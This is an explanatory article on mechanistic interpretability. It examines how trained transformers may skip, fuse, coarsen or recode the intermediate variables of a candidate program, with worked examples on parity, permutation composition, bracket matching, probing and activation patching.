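# Trained transformers that skip or fuse the intermediate variables of a candidate program

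## What it means to look for a program's variables inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its behaviour. Much of the work concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that people specify how such a network learns but not what it learns, so its weights come without a description of the method they carry out. A researcher who wants that description often starts by guessing a candidate program, a symbolic procedure that might describe how the network computes its answers.

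A candidate program computes intermediate variables between its input and output. If a network runs the program, these variables should appear among its activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input. Sometimes a network answers correctly even though the variables are absent or have no influence on its answer. It is hard to judge how strongly this counts against the program, because a network can depart from a program in several ways, some of which leave most of the program accurate as a description of the network. The problem is older than transformers, and Barez and colleagues connect today's work with 1990s research that described trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, as finite-state machines.

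### Two programs for one task

The parity task is to read a string of bits and report, after each bit, whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1.

One program for the task keeps a single state bit. The bit starts at 0 and flips whenever the next input is a 1, so it runs through 1, 1, 0, 1. Another program keeps a running count of the ones, which goes 1, 1, 2, 3, and takes the remainder after division by 2. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses this pair to contrast an iterative solution with a parallel one. The two programs give the same output on every input, so testing outputs alone cannot distinguish them. However, the state-bit program computes the fourth answer from the third, while the counting program computes it from the total without using the third answer.

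In this example, the intermediate variables of the state-bit program are the same numbers as the outputs, so any network that solves the task will eventually hold a 0 at the third place. Finding that 0 therefore does not favour the state-bit program. Evidence for the program would have to show that the network uses the 0 to work out what follows.

### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or, in the parity task, single bits. Each token occupies a position, and at each position the network maintains a vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it, in two stages:

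$$x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{Attention}(x_1,\dots,x_t), \qquad x_t \leftarrow x_t + \mathrm{MLP}(x_t)$$

Attention moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to each position it may draw on (in most language models, the current one and those before it) and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the residual stream as a kind of memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones.

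A transformer processes all positions in parallel within a layer and runs its layers one after another. A result that the MLP writes at position 3 can therefore reach position 4 only through the attention of a later layer, so the state-bit program needs another layer for every further input symbol. The counting program fits into a single layer. If attention spreads its weight evenly over all positions so far, it returns the running average of the bits, which for 1, 0, 1, 1 is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The MLP can then multiply this average by the position number to get the count and reduce it modulo 2.

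### Semiautomata and permutations

Parity belongs to a large family of tasks. A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of input symbols $\Sigma$, and a rule $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the next symbol:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

For parity, the states and the symbols are both 0 and 1, and $\delta$ adds them modulo 2. Each symbol can also be treated as a function from states to states, where 0 leaves the state bit alone and 1 flips it. A string of symbols is then a chain of these functions. The chain 1, 0, 1, 1 flips the bit three times, which is equivalent to flipping it once. Liu and colleagues note that semiautomata also cover bracket matching up to a fixed depth, some arithmetic and the turns of a Rubik's cube. They use "shortcut" to mean a simulation that needs far fewer sequential steps than there are symbols, which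 doesn't imply that it is inaccurate. They prove that transformers can represent a shortcut for every semiautomaton.

Several experiments use a richer example, the rearrangement of objects. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, write 42315 for the permutation of five objects that swaps the first and fourth and leaves the others in place. It turns ABCDE into DBCAE. Applying 12534 next moves the object in third place to fifth and the last two objects forward one place each, which gives DBAEC. The composition of the two permutations, the single permutation with the same effect, is 32514. Unlike in parity, order matters, so applying 12534 to ABCDE first and then 42315 gives a different result, EBDAC. Tracking five objects through a series of permutations is a semiautomaton with 120 states, one for each possible order.

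Every permutation also has a parity, which is odd if producing it takes an odd number of two-object swaps and even otherwise. The permutation 42315 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 12534 takes two, so it is even. Their composition takes three and is odd, because the parity of a composition is the sum of the parities modulo 2. A network can therefore find the parity of a long series of permutations by solving the bit-counting task above, without working out where any object ends up.

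### RASP, and what a program commits its author to

The claim that a network runs a particular program is too vague to test until someone specifies what running it would involve inside a transformer. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) provides a language for specifying this, called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language). A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their indices, and creates new sequences in two main ways. Elementwise operations, which correspond to the MLP, compute a new value at each position from values already there. The operations `select` and `aggregate` together correspond to attention. For each position, `select` marks which positions it draws on, and `aggregate` averages the values at those positions. Nothing else moves information between positions. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, RASP has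 no loops whose length depends on the input.

The counting program, adapted from a routine in that paper, takes four lines:

```
prevs    = select(indices, indices, <=)
fraction = aggregate(prevs, tokens)
count    = fraction * (indices + 1)
parity   = count % 2
```

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| `fraction` | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| `count` | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
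| `parity` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Weiss and colleagues give a rule for laying such a program out on a transformer. Each aggregation becomes an attention head in a layer later than all of its inputs, and each elementwise operation goes into the earliest layer where its inputs are available. The rule puts `fraction` in the attention of the first layer, and `count` and `parity` in the MLP that follows. For the state-bit program, the programmer has to write each update separately, using one aggregation per update to fetch the previous position's bit. The second state bit then appears after layer 1, the third after layer 2 and the fourth after layer 3. The two programs therefore imply conflicting claims about which values exist, at which positions, and in what order.

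A layout of this kind proves that a transformer could run the program, but not that training will produce one that does. The first experiments with RASP gave mixed results. When Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer to count how often each token occurs in its input, its attention pattern closely resembled the one their program prescribes. But their sorting program needs two layers, and transformers trained to sort with only one layer still averaged 99.0% accuracy, against 99.8% with two. The one-layer networks spread their attention fairly evenly, apparently exploiting the small alphabet. Once a network has counted each symbol, it can work out the sorted sequence at every position without moving more information between positions. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) still describes it as an open question whether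 trained models implement simple, readable programs, and offers evidence that some small ones do.

### Reading a variable and changing it

A probe is a small predictor that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. A linear probe predicts a variable $z$ as $Wh + b$, where $h$ is the residual-stream vector at a given position and layer. The researcher fits the matrix $W$ and offset $b$ on one set of inputs and measures the probe's accuracy on others. If the accuracy is high, the variable is decodable at that position and layer. The researcher can repeat this at each layer to compare where the variable becomes decodable with where the program requires it.

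A linear probe can mislead whether it succeeds or fails. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden quantities through a fixed random transformation and then through an untrained network. Linear probes recovered both quantities almost perfectly once the network was about 100 units wide, so a probe can succeed because a network has many varied features, even if it has learned nothing. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present in a form that it reads poorly. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a case in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

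Even an accurate probe shows only that information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers intervene. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting some activations with those saved from a run on a different input and observing how the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) uses the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If inserting an activation from the Eiffel Tower run at the same layer and position of the Colosseum run shifts the answer from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries enough information to change the answer.

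For parity, a well-chosen patch distinguishes the two programs. Suppose the clean input is 1, 0, 1, 1, with state bits 1, 1, 0, 1, and the corrupted input is 0, 0, 1, 1, with state bits 0, 0, 1, 0. The test runs the network on the corrupted input but replaces the residual stream at position 3 with its clean version, at the layer where the third state bit has just appeared. Under the state-bit program, position 4 then fetches a 0 instead of a 1, adds its own input, and returns the clean answer, 1. Under the counting program, position 4 has already collected the raw bits by that layer, so its answer stays at 0. A linear probe could read the third state bit equally well in both networks.

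Li and colleagues measure the effect of a patch with a normalised logit difference. Write $\mathrm{LD}$ for the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. Then

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value near 1 means that the patch restored the clean answer, and a value near 0 that it had no effect.

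The gap between decodable and used variables has been observed in trained transformers. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, yet removing the directions that encode depth did not lower accuracy on harder versions of the task. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link. However, further interventions indicated that the depth directions help determine where attention goes, so calling them unused would be too strong. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, make the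 same distinction for arithmetic, between quantities that a network represents and quantities that it uses to compute its answer.

Activations can also affect a network's output even when probes recover little information about the variable from them. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that patching some middle-layer activations changed the predicted count, although probes recovered little information about the count from them. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from activations that no longer affected the prediction.

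### Skip, fuse, coarsen and recode

If a probe for an intermediate variable fails in a network that solves the task, the failure could have at least four explanations, each with different consequences for the candidate program.

The network may *skip* the variable, meaning that it computes the answer without using it. A transformer that solves parity by counting skips the state-bit program's variables. The state-bit program has to bring the third state bit to position 4 before it can compute the fourth. The counting network doesn't bring it there, so a linear probe for the third state bit at position 4 can fail. The state-bit program is therefore wrong about how this network obtains its answer, however accurately it predicts the outputs. A skipped variable may still be decodable somewhere, as the third state bit is at position 3, so a successful probe does not rule out skipping.

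A network *fuses* steps when it carries out several of them in one operation and never separately holds the values passed between them. For example, a network that reports only the final parity might handle the input two bits at a time. Given 1, 0, 1, 1, one layer combines the starting state, 0, with the first pair to get the state 1, and the next combines that state with the second pair to get the final state, again 1. The network never computes the states after the first and third bits. Liu and colleagues mention solutions of this kind, in which each layer performs a block of consecutive transitions. Fusing can also happen by design. The compiler that Lindner and colleagues built to turn RASP programs into transformer weights merges consecutive elementwise operations into one. If a network fuses a program's steps, the program still describes the larger steps correctly, and its only error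 is dividing them into smaller steps that the network doesn't perform separately.

A network may instead *coarsen* a variable, keeping only some of the distinctions that the variable makes. Suppose the task is to say whether a series of permutations ends in an even or an odd arrangement, and the candidate program composes the permutations in full before it checks the parity of the result. After 42315 and 12534, the program holds 32514, one of 120 possible arrangements. A network that adds the parities of the permutations holds only "odd", which is true of 60 of them. A probe can then recover the parity of the arrangement but not the arrangement itself. The network follows the same steps as the candidate program in the same order, but its variable at each step carries less information.

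Finally, the network may *recode* the variable, holding the information in a form or place that the chosen probe does not read. After attention in the one-layer counting network, the residual stream at position 4 contains the fraction 3/4 and the position number 4. The count, 3, is their product, but a linear probe cannot multiply two quantities that both vary. The probe therefore fails when trained across all positions, although it succeeds when trained on position 4 alone, where the multiplier is constant. The failure is due to the probe's limitations, and the counting program may be exactly right. The labels can also overlap. If the MLP multiplies and reduces modulo 2 in one operation, the network has both recoded the count and fused the steps on either side of it.

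## Why a shallow transformer can do without the program's states

The number of layers in a transformer can rule out a candidate program without training a probe. Each layer reads only what the layers below it have written, so a network with $L$ layers can compute a chain of at most $L$ results in which each depends on the one before. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) explain in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* that a program that updates a state with every input symbol will therefore run out of layers on a long enough input, because each new state depends on the previous one and has to lie in a deeper layer. A six-layer transformer that spends one layer on each update can run the state-bit program for parity on up to seven symbols, since the first state bit is simply the first input. If the network still answers correctly after 1,000 symbols, it must compute parity another way.

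This argument applies to a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its intermediate results as text (chain-of-thought reasoning) starts again at the bottom layer with each token, so it can carry a state forward for as long as it keeps writing. Looping the same layers doesn't help in the same way because, as Mozer and colleagues point out, a loop only makes the network deeper, and the states still move to higher layers with every symbol.

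### The cost of packing updates into a layer

A transformer needs fewer layers if each layer performs several updates. Liu and colleagues consider a network for $T$ symbols in which each of $\sqrt{T}$ layers performs $\sqrt{T}$ consecutive updates. For 100 symbols, there are ten layers with ten updates each. A layer that exploits no regularity in the task must treat every possible block of ten symbols as a separate case. Its width, the number of units working in parallel, must grow at least in proportion to $|\Sigma|^{\sqrt{T}}$, where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different symbols. With two symbols there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases, which is manageable. If the symbols are the 120 permutations of five objects, there are $120^{10}$ cases, or about $6 \times 10^{20}$.

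The formal definition of a shortcut allows networks of this kind. It requires a network for every length $T$ that gives the correct state at every position for every input, and it requires the depth $D(T)$ to grow more slowly than the input:

$$\frac{D(T)}{T} \to 0 \quad \text{as } T \to \infty$$

A very wide network of constant depth that memorises the answer to every input also meets this definition, so Liu and colleagues focus on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with the length of the input and the numbers of states and symbols. These networks have to use the structure of the task, and Liu and colleagues' constructions do this by computing variables other than the program's states.

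### Functions in place of states

A network that processes a sequence in parallel has to process stretches in the middle before it has computed the state at their start. It can still compute which state a stretch would lead to from each possible starting state. It can store each symbol's function from states to states as a list. With three states, the list [1, 1, 2] sends state 1 to 1, state 2 to 1 and state 3 to 2. If the next symbol has the list [3, 1, 2], the two symbols together have the list [3, 3, 1].

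Function composition is associative (the grouping doesn't affect the result), so the network can compose neighbouring functions first and join the results later. This is called an associative scan. Liu and colleagues use it in Theorem 1 to simulate any semiautomaton in $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers. In layer $\ell$, one attention head retrieves the list at the current position, another retrieves the list $2^{\ell-1}$ positions back, and the MLP composes them. Each position covers two symbols after the first layer, four after the second and eight after the third.

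The construction replaces the program's states with functions, each describing the effect of one stretch of input. Each function is stored as a list with one entry per state, which takes more room than a single state, but the MLP's width grows only with the square of the number of states. Extra positions before the input hold a list that sends every state to the starting state. Once a stretch reaches back to these positions, all the entries in its list agree, and their common value is the current state. The construction needs 10 layers for 1,000 symbols and 17 for 100,000.

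*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) extends the method to other associative operations. If $b$ transformer layers can combine two values, a number of layers proportional to $b \log n$ can combine $n$ values. The paper also notes that Theorem 1 is non-uniform, meaning it provides a separate network for each input length.

### A scan over four permutations

A scan over permutations of five objects can be followed in full. Each permutation is written as five digits, and each digit gives the place to which the corresponding object moves, so 42315 sends the first object to fourth place. The product $a_0a_1$ means applying $a_0$ first and $a_1$ second, and positions in the sequence are numbered from 0.

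| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $a_0$ = 42315 | $a_1$ = 12534 | $a_2$ = 21345 | $a_3$ = 23451 |
| After layer 1 | $a_0$ = 42315 | $a_0a_1$ = 32514 | $a_1a_2$ = 21534 | $a_2a_3$ = 32451 |
| After layer 2 | $a_0$ = 42315 | $a_0a_1$ = 32514 | $a_0a_1a_2$ = 31524 | $a_0a_1a_2a_3$ = 42135 |

In layer 1, each position combines its own permutation with the one before it, which puts $a_0a_1$ at position 1 and $a_2a_3$ at position 3. In layer 2, each position combines its result with the one two places back. Position 3 combines $a_0a_1$ with $a_2a_3$ and gets 42135, which turns ABCDE into CBDAE.

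A program that tracks the state one permutation at a time reaches the same answer through 31524, the state after three permutations. In the network, 31524 first appears at position 2 in layer 2, while position 3 is computing the final answer from the results of layer 1. After layer 1, position 2 holds only $a_1a_2$. A probe at position 2 after layer 2 could therefore read 31524 perfectly, yet patching the vector there would not change the answer at position 3. Patching position 2 after layer 1 would not change it either, because position 3 uses position 2 only in layer 1, when it reads the original input $a_2$.

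The state after two permutations, 32514, contributes to the final answer. In a scan over $2^L$ symbols, the final answer uses exactly $L$ of the earlier states, those after $1, 2, 4, \ldots, 2^{L-1}$ symbols. With 1,024 symbols, it uses 10 of the 1,023 earlier states.

Whether a state is used also depends on which output is being computed. If the input has eight permutations, a third layer at position 6 combines $a_0a_1a_2$ with the product $a_3a_4a_5a_6$. The state $a_0a_1a_2$ is therefore used for the seventh answer, although it wasn't used for the fourth. Li and colleagues found evidence of such scans in transformers trained to compose permutations.

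A language model can also compute a value in too late a layer, with worse consequences. Mozer and colleagues discuss a study in which a model read a story about a man who takes his fishing pole to "the bank". Only the deeper layers represented this as a river bank. The early layers at later positions could not use that result, and the model answered as though the bank were likely to have a cash machine.

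### Counters and memories

Parity needs only one layer, because attention can add up the whole input at once. Theorem 2 of Liu and colleagues shows that solvable semiautomata, a large class, have shortcuts whose depth doesn't increase with input length. The proof relies on the Krohn-Rhodes theorem, a 1965 result in algebra that breaks every semiautomaton into simpler components, much as a whole number breaks into prime factors. The components are memories and groups of permutations. A semiautomaton is solvable if counters are enough to build all the groups. Tracking objects through a series of permutations is solvable for four objects but not for five.

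A counter adds up its inputs modulo some number $n$. Liu and colleagues build one from a single layer, in which attention does the adding and the MLP takes the remainder. Unlike the one-layer parity network that averages the bits, theirs has an extra position at the start that absorbs part of the attention. Its share shrinks as the input grows, so every symbol always receives the same weight, $1/(2T)$. The attention output is then the total divided by a fixed number, so a single linear probe could read the total at every position, which it could not do in the averaging network. The same probe can therefore succeed on one network and fail on another, even when both run the same counting program.

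A memory keeps a value until a new one overwrites it. Given the inputs "write 2, wait, write 1, wait, wait", a step-by-step program copies the value forward, giving the states 2, 2, 1, 1, 1. In the transformer, one attention head attends directly to the most recent write. Its score rises with position and is lowered at every "wait", so position 5 reads the 1 from position 3. Position 4 holds the same value, but position 5 doesn't use it.

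Larger semiautomata require several components, and the states of earlier components determine the inputs to later ones. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a car on a circular track that can either advance or turn around. Suppose the track has eight places, numbered 0 to 7, and the car starts at 0 facing forwards.

| Input | advance 3 | reverse | advance 5 | reverse | advance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
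| Direction | + | − | − | + | + |
| Signed move | +3 | 0 | −5 | 0 | +4 |
| Running total | 3 | 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 |
| Place | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

A step-by-step program would move the car from place 3 to place 6 and then to place 2. The network instead counts the reversals to find the car's direction at every moment, gives each move a sign, and adds up the signed moves. The total is 2, which gives the final place. The network therefore uses one half of the program's state, the car's direction, but doesn't use the other half, the car's place after each move, such as place 6.

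A constant-depth construction can still need many layers. For a solvable group of permutations, the proof bounds the depth at three times the base-2 logarithm of the group's size. The group of all permutations of four objects has 24 elements, so it needs at most 13 layers for inputs of any length. A scan with 13 layers can handle 8,192 symbols, so the constant-depth construction may save layers only on very long inputs. For semiautomata in general, the width can also grow extremely fast with the number of states.

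Researchers also cannot learn from the theorem which counters and memories to look for. Liu and colleagues describe the decomposition as non-constructive, meaning that it guarantees suitable components exist without giving a practical way to find them. Probes for the program's states might miss these components entirely.

### Finding the last wall

Some tasks have even shallower shortcuts. In the simplest gridworld, an agent moves left or right along a line of places numbered 0 to $S$, and a move into the wall at either end has no effect. The walls prevent the network from simply adding up the moves. In this example $S$ is 3 and the agent starts at 0:

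| Input | right | right | right | right | left | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Running total, ignoring walls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The final total is 2, but the agent is at place 1 because the wall blocked the fourth move. To correct the total, the network only has to compute when the agent was last at a wall and which wall it was. Theorem 3 of Liu and colleagues shows how to compute both without following the agent step by step.

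The method searches back from the current position until it has found $S+1$ different totals. It then finds the latest occurrences of the highest and lowest totals in that stretch. At the later of these two occurrences, the agent was at a wall, the right-hand wall if the total was the highest and the left-hand wall if it was the lowest. In the example, the four different totals are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the highest comes later than the lowest, so the agent was at place 3 after the fourth move. The total has since fallen by 2, so the agent is now at place 1.

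The first attention layer computes the running totals. The second has $2S+1$ heads, each of which searches for the latest position at which the total differed from the current one by a particular amount. The totals and the positions of these matches replace the program's states, so the transformer computes the agent's place after the sixth move without using its place after the fifth.

Two attention layers are enough for a line of any length, but the MLP that compares the matches may have to grow. With ordinary units, it needs either a depth that grows with the logarithm of $S$ or a width that grows exponentially with $S$. Liu and colleagues can avoid both by adding a max-pooling operation, which picks the largest of several numbers in one step.

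### Where constant depth runs out

Theorem 4 gives the reason the method of counters and memories stops at solvable semiautomata. It compares two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, which are defined by the circuits that can solve them. TC0 circuits have fixed depth and polynomial size, and can include gates that take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC1 circuits have gates with only a few inputs each, but their depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, but nobody has proved whether the reverse is true.

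A 1986 result by David Barrington implies that simulating a non-solvable semiautomaton is as hard as any problem in NC1. Liu and colleagues combine this with an argument that a transformer with constant depth, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC0. If such a transformer could simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton on inputs of every length, TC0 and NC1 would be equal, but most researchers expect that they differ. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) still states the limit under that assumption.

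The smallest non-solvable group of permutations consists of the 60 even permutations of five objects. The group of all 120 permutations of five objects is also non-solvable, so a network that correctly tracks their arrangement on ever longer inputs presumably needs ever more layers. It doesn't need one layer per permutation, because a scan of logarithmic depth is enough by Theorem 1. The theorem doesn't settle what a fixed-depth network can do on inputs of limited length. A network too shallow to track the full arrangement could still track its parity, which takes only a counter.

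### Fusing steps at a single position

Shortcuts for semiautomata change how information moves between positions. Intermediate variables can also disappear when the program's steps all take place at one position. Suppose that a program computes $y = f(x)$ and then $z = g(y)$. The MLP in a transformer layer can learn the combined function

$$z = g(f(x))$$

in one operation, in which case $y$ never enters the residual stream. Take the car again, and suppose that the task is to say whether it is in the first half of the track, places 0 to 3. The program turns a running total of −2 into place 6 and then answers "no". An MLP can map −2 directly to "no".

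The proofs by Liu and colleagues show what such an MLP might look like. Its hidden units form indicators, each responding to one possible value of $x$, and the output weights attach an answer to each indicator. The width depends on how many values $x$ can take, not on how many steps the program would need to get from $x$ to $z$. Training that rewards only correct final answers does not directly reward computing $y$ separately.

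Probing this MLP's hidden units would not show whether it computes $y$. Each value of $x$ has its own indicator, so any function of $x$ is a weighted sum of the indicators. A linear probe could therefore recover the car's place, but it could equally well recover the square of the running total or any other function of that total, including functions that no one would put in a program.

Liu and colleagues leave some steps unfused. In their method for tasks like the car, one layer uses attention only to copy each position to itself, so that its MLP can convert the moves into signed moves. They say in a footnote that they could have merged this MLP with its neighbour, but kept the two apart to limit the depth of each MLP. If the task asks only for the car's place, a merged MLP could go from the number of reversals to the signed move without writing the direction to the residual stream. The network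 would follow the same method, but a probe for the direction might fail.

Attention makes fusion harder, because the network has to distinguish forward from backward moves before it adds them. Even so, a single layer can sometimes replace a series of updates at different positions. Mozer and colleagues describe cases in which the chain of updates reduces to one function $g$ that a transformer layer can compute. In the notation for semiautomata, the layer computes $q_t = g(q_0, \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_t)$ directly, without computing the intermediate states. Such a $g$ exists only for some updates, including the one for parity.

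### Bracket matching without a stack-like pattern

Attention patterns show which positions each position draws on, so they are a natural place to look for a program. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, tested how much these patterns reveal about bracket matching. In their task, a network reads a string with several types of bracket and predicts what can come next. The string "[()]" is valid, but "([)]" is not. The usual program keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open with the most recent on top. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. A transformer that followed this program in an obvious way would attend to the most recent bracket still open.

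Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with many other attention patterns. They assume that nesting never exceeds a fixed depth and that the first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They also assume a form of layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard length, without the small constant that usually prevents division by zero. Write $s(x, b)$ for the attention score that bracket $x$ gives to bracket $b$. The scores then have to satisfy a balance condition for every matching pair and any two closing brackets $x$ and $y$:

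$$s(x, \text{open}) - s(x, \text{close}) = s(y, \text{open}) - s(y, \text{close})$$

The condition is necessary for perfect predictions on strings of every length, provided that every bracket contributes something to the result after normalisation. The proof works by inserting more and more copies of a matched pair into a string. Matched pairs don't affect which closing bracket comes next, so their contributions must cancel. Otherwise they would eventually outweigh the contributions of the brackets that are still open.

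Completely uniform attention satisfies the condition, since both sides are zero. In the string "([()", the contributions of the matched pair "()" cancel, leaving "(" at depth 1 and "[" at depth 2. The deeper bracket is the more recent, so the next closing bracket must be "]". Averaging over a longer string makes these contributions smaller, but the normalisation restores their scale. An MLP then computes the answer. The proof that the condition is sufficient uses a six-layer MLP, far deeper than usual, and suitably distinct vectors for the brackets.

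In this construction, the network encodes the stack in a different form, and the uniform attention pattern reveals nothing about it. The output of attention still depends on which brackets are open, and the first four layers of the MLP in the proof extract the type of the most recent open bracket. A search of the attention pattern would miss this variable, but a suitable probe of the activations might find it.

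Wen and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the transformers predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy on similar strings, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The patterns also varied between training runs. Across 40 random starting points, the average squared difference between two patterns was 2.20 for transformers with position information and 2.27 for those without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. The average fell to 0.24 when the researchers fixed the first layer to output only bracket type and depth.

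These networks had not learned a perfect method, because their accuracy dropped on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, though a training penalty that encouraged balance improved it. Stack-like attention is not always rare. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer bracket networks that relied heavily on attention from each closing bracket to its partner, so training can evidently produce either kind of solution.

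Wen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently large random transformer can approximate either of two smaller transformers if the right weights are set to zero. For any one matrix chosen in advance, the two resulting networks can very likely have the same weights in that matrix. Inspecting that matrix alone would then give no information about which of the two functions the network computes.

### What the proofs leave to training

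Theorems 1 to 3 show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that trained networks match their proofs, and they point out that their constructions follow several incompatible methods. For example, a network could solve parity by a scan or by a count. Mozer and colleagues make a similar point about the proofs that logarithmic depth is enough, which show that someone can construct a solution but not that a network can learn one.

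Results about what transformers can represent also don't reliably predict how well trained ones handle inputs longer than those in training. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* examines this for regular languages, the sets of strings that a finite-state machine can recognise. It cites evidence that transformers learn some languages inside and some outside each of the classes identified by earlier theorems, and concludes that those theorems don't explain which languages transformers handle at greater lengths. Researchers have to study a trained network itself to find out which variables it uses.

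## Probing and patching networks trained to compose permutations

Probes and patches are most informative when rival programs would produce different results and the researcher has derived those results in advance. Li and colleagues did this for the task of tracking objects through a series of permutations. They described four algorithms that a transformer might run, derived the probing and patching results expected under each, and compared these with the results from trained networks.

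The networks read a series of permutations $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ and output the current state, $s_t = a_0a_1\cdots a_t$, at every position. Li and colleagues generated one million different series of 100 permutations, both for three objects (the group $S_3$, with 6 states) and for five ($S_5$, with 120). They trained on 90% of the series and kept the rest for analysis. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on ordinary text. They trained it further on the permutation task for 20 passes through the data.

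Training rewards the correct state at every position, so a successful network has to hold $s_t$ at position $t$ by its last layer. Finding the state there doesn't favour any of the four algorithms, which differ in how early each state appears and which positions contribute to the final answer.

### Four algorithms

We write $h_{t,l}$ for what the residual stream holds at position $t$ after layer $l$. Before the first layer, each position holds only its own permutation, so $h_{t,0} = a_t$.

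The *sequential* algorithm composes the permutations one at a time from left to right:

$$h_{t,l} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{for } l < t \\ s_t & \text{for } l \ge t \end{cases}$$

At layer $t$, position $t$ composes the previous state, $s_{t-1}$, with its own permutation, $a_t$. For example, position 5 holds $a_5$ through the first four layers. In the fifth layer, it reads $s_4$, which position 4 computed in the fourth layer, and composes it with $a_5$.

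The *associative* algorithm is an associative scan. After layer $l$, position $t$ holds the product, in order, of the latest $2^l$ permutations, which it gets by combining its previous product with the one $2^{l-1}$ places back:

$$h_{t,l} = \prod_{i=t-2^l+1}^{t} a_i$$

Once the stretch reaches the start of the series, the position holds $s_t$ and keeps it.

The *parallel* algorithm computes all the states within a fixed number of layers, $l_P$, however long the series is:

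$$h_{t,l} = s_t \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and all } l \ge l_P$$

The six arrangements of three objects correspond to the positions of a car on a circular track with three places, facing forwards or backwards. A network can therefore count the swaps modulo 2 to get the car's direction, then add up the signed rotations modulo 3 to get its place. Li and colleagues consider this method only for three objects, because five objects presumably need more layers as the sequence of permutations gets longer. The general rule doesn't specify what the residual stream holds before layer $l_P$.

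The *parity-associative* algorithm stores two values at each position, the parity of the state, $\epsilon$, and a "parity complement", $\kappa$, which contains whatever else is necessary to identify the state. The network computes the parity of every state early on, in a fixed number of layers, by counting odd permutations. It computes the complement by a scan:

$$h_{t,l} = (\epsilon_{t,l},\, \kappa_{t,l}), \qquad \kappa_{t,l} = \mathrm{comp}\left(\kappa_{t-2^{l-1},\,l-1}\,\kappa_{t,\,l-1}\right)$$

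For the series 42315, 12534, 21345, 23451, the parities of the four states are odd, odd, even, even. After the network has counted, the last position holds "even", which leaves 60 of the 120 arrangements. The scan then has to find the correct one.

Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this algorithm, and they deliberately leave the operation $\mathrm{comp}$ vague. Even for three objects, $\mathrm{comp}$ needs more than the two complements. A swap reverses the direction of later rotations, so the complement of a combined stretch also depends on the parity of its first half.

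### Predictions for the probes

Li and colleagues train two linear probes at each layer, one for the state $s_t$ and one for its parity. For a series of $T$ permutations, the sequential algorithm has computed $s_0$ to $s_l$ after layer $l$, which is $l+1$ states, or roughly $l/T$ of the total. In the scan, each position has combined a stretch of up to $2^l$ permutations after layer $l$. That stretch reaches back to the start for positions $0$ to $2^l - 1$, so the share of states computed is $2^l/T$ until it reaches 1. In the parallel algorithm, the share reaches 1 at layer $l_P$ for any $T$.

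With 100 permutations and 12 layers, the sequential algorithm would finish with only 13 correct states. The scan would have 64 correct states after six layers and all 100 after seven.

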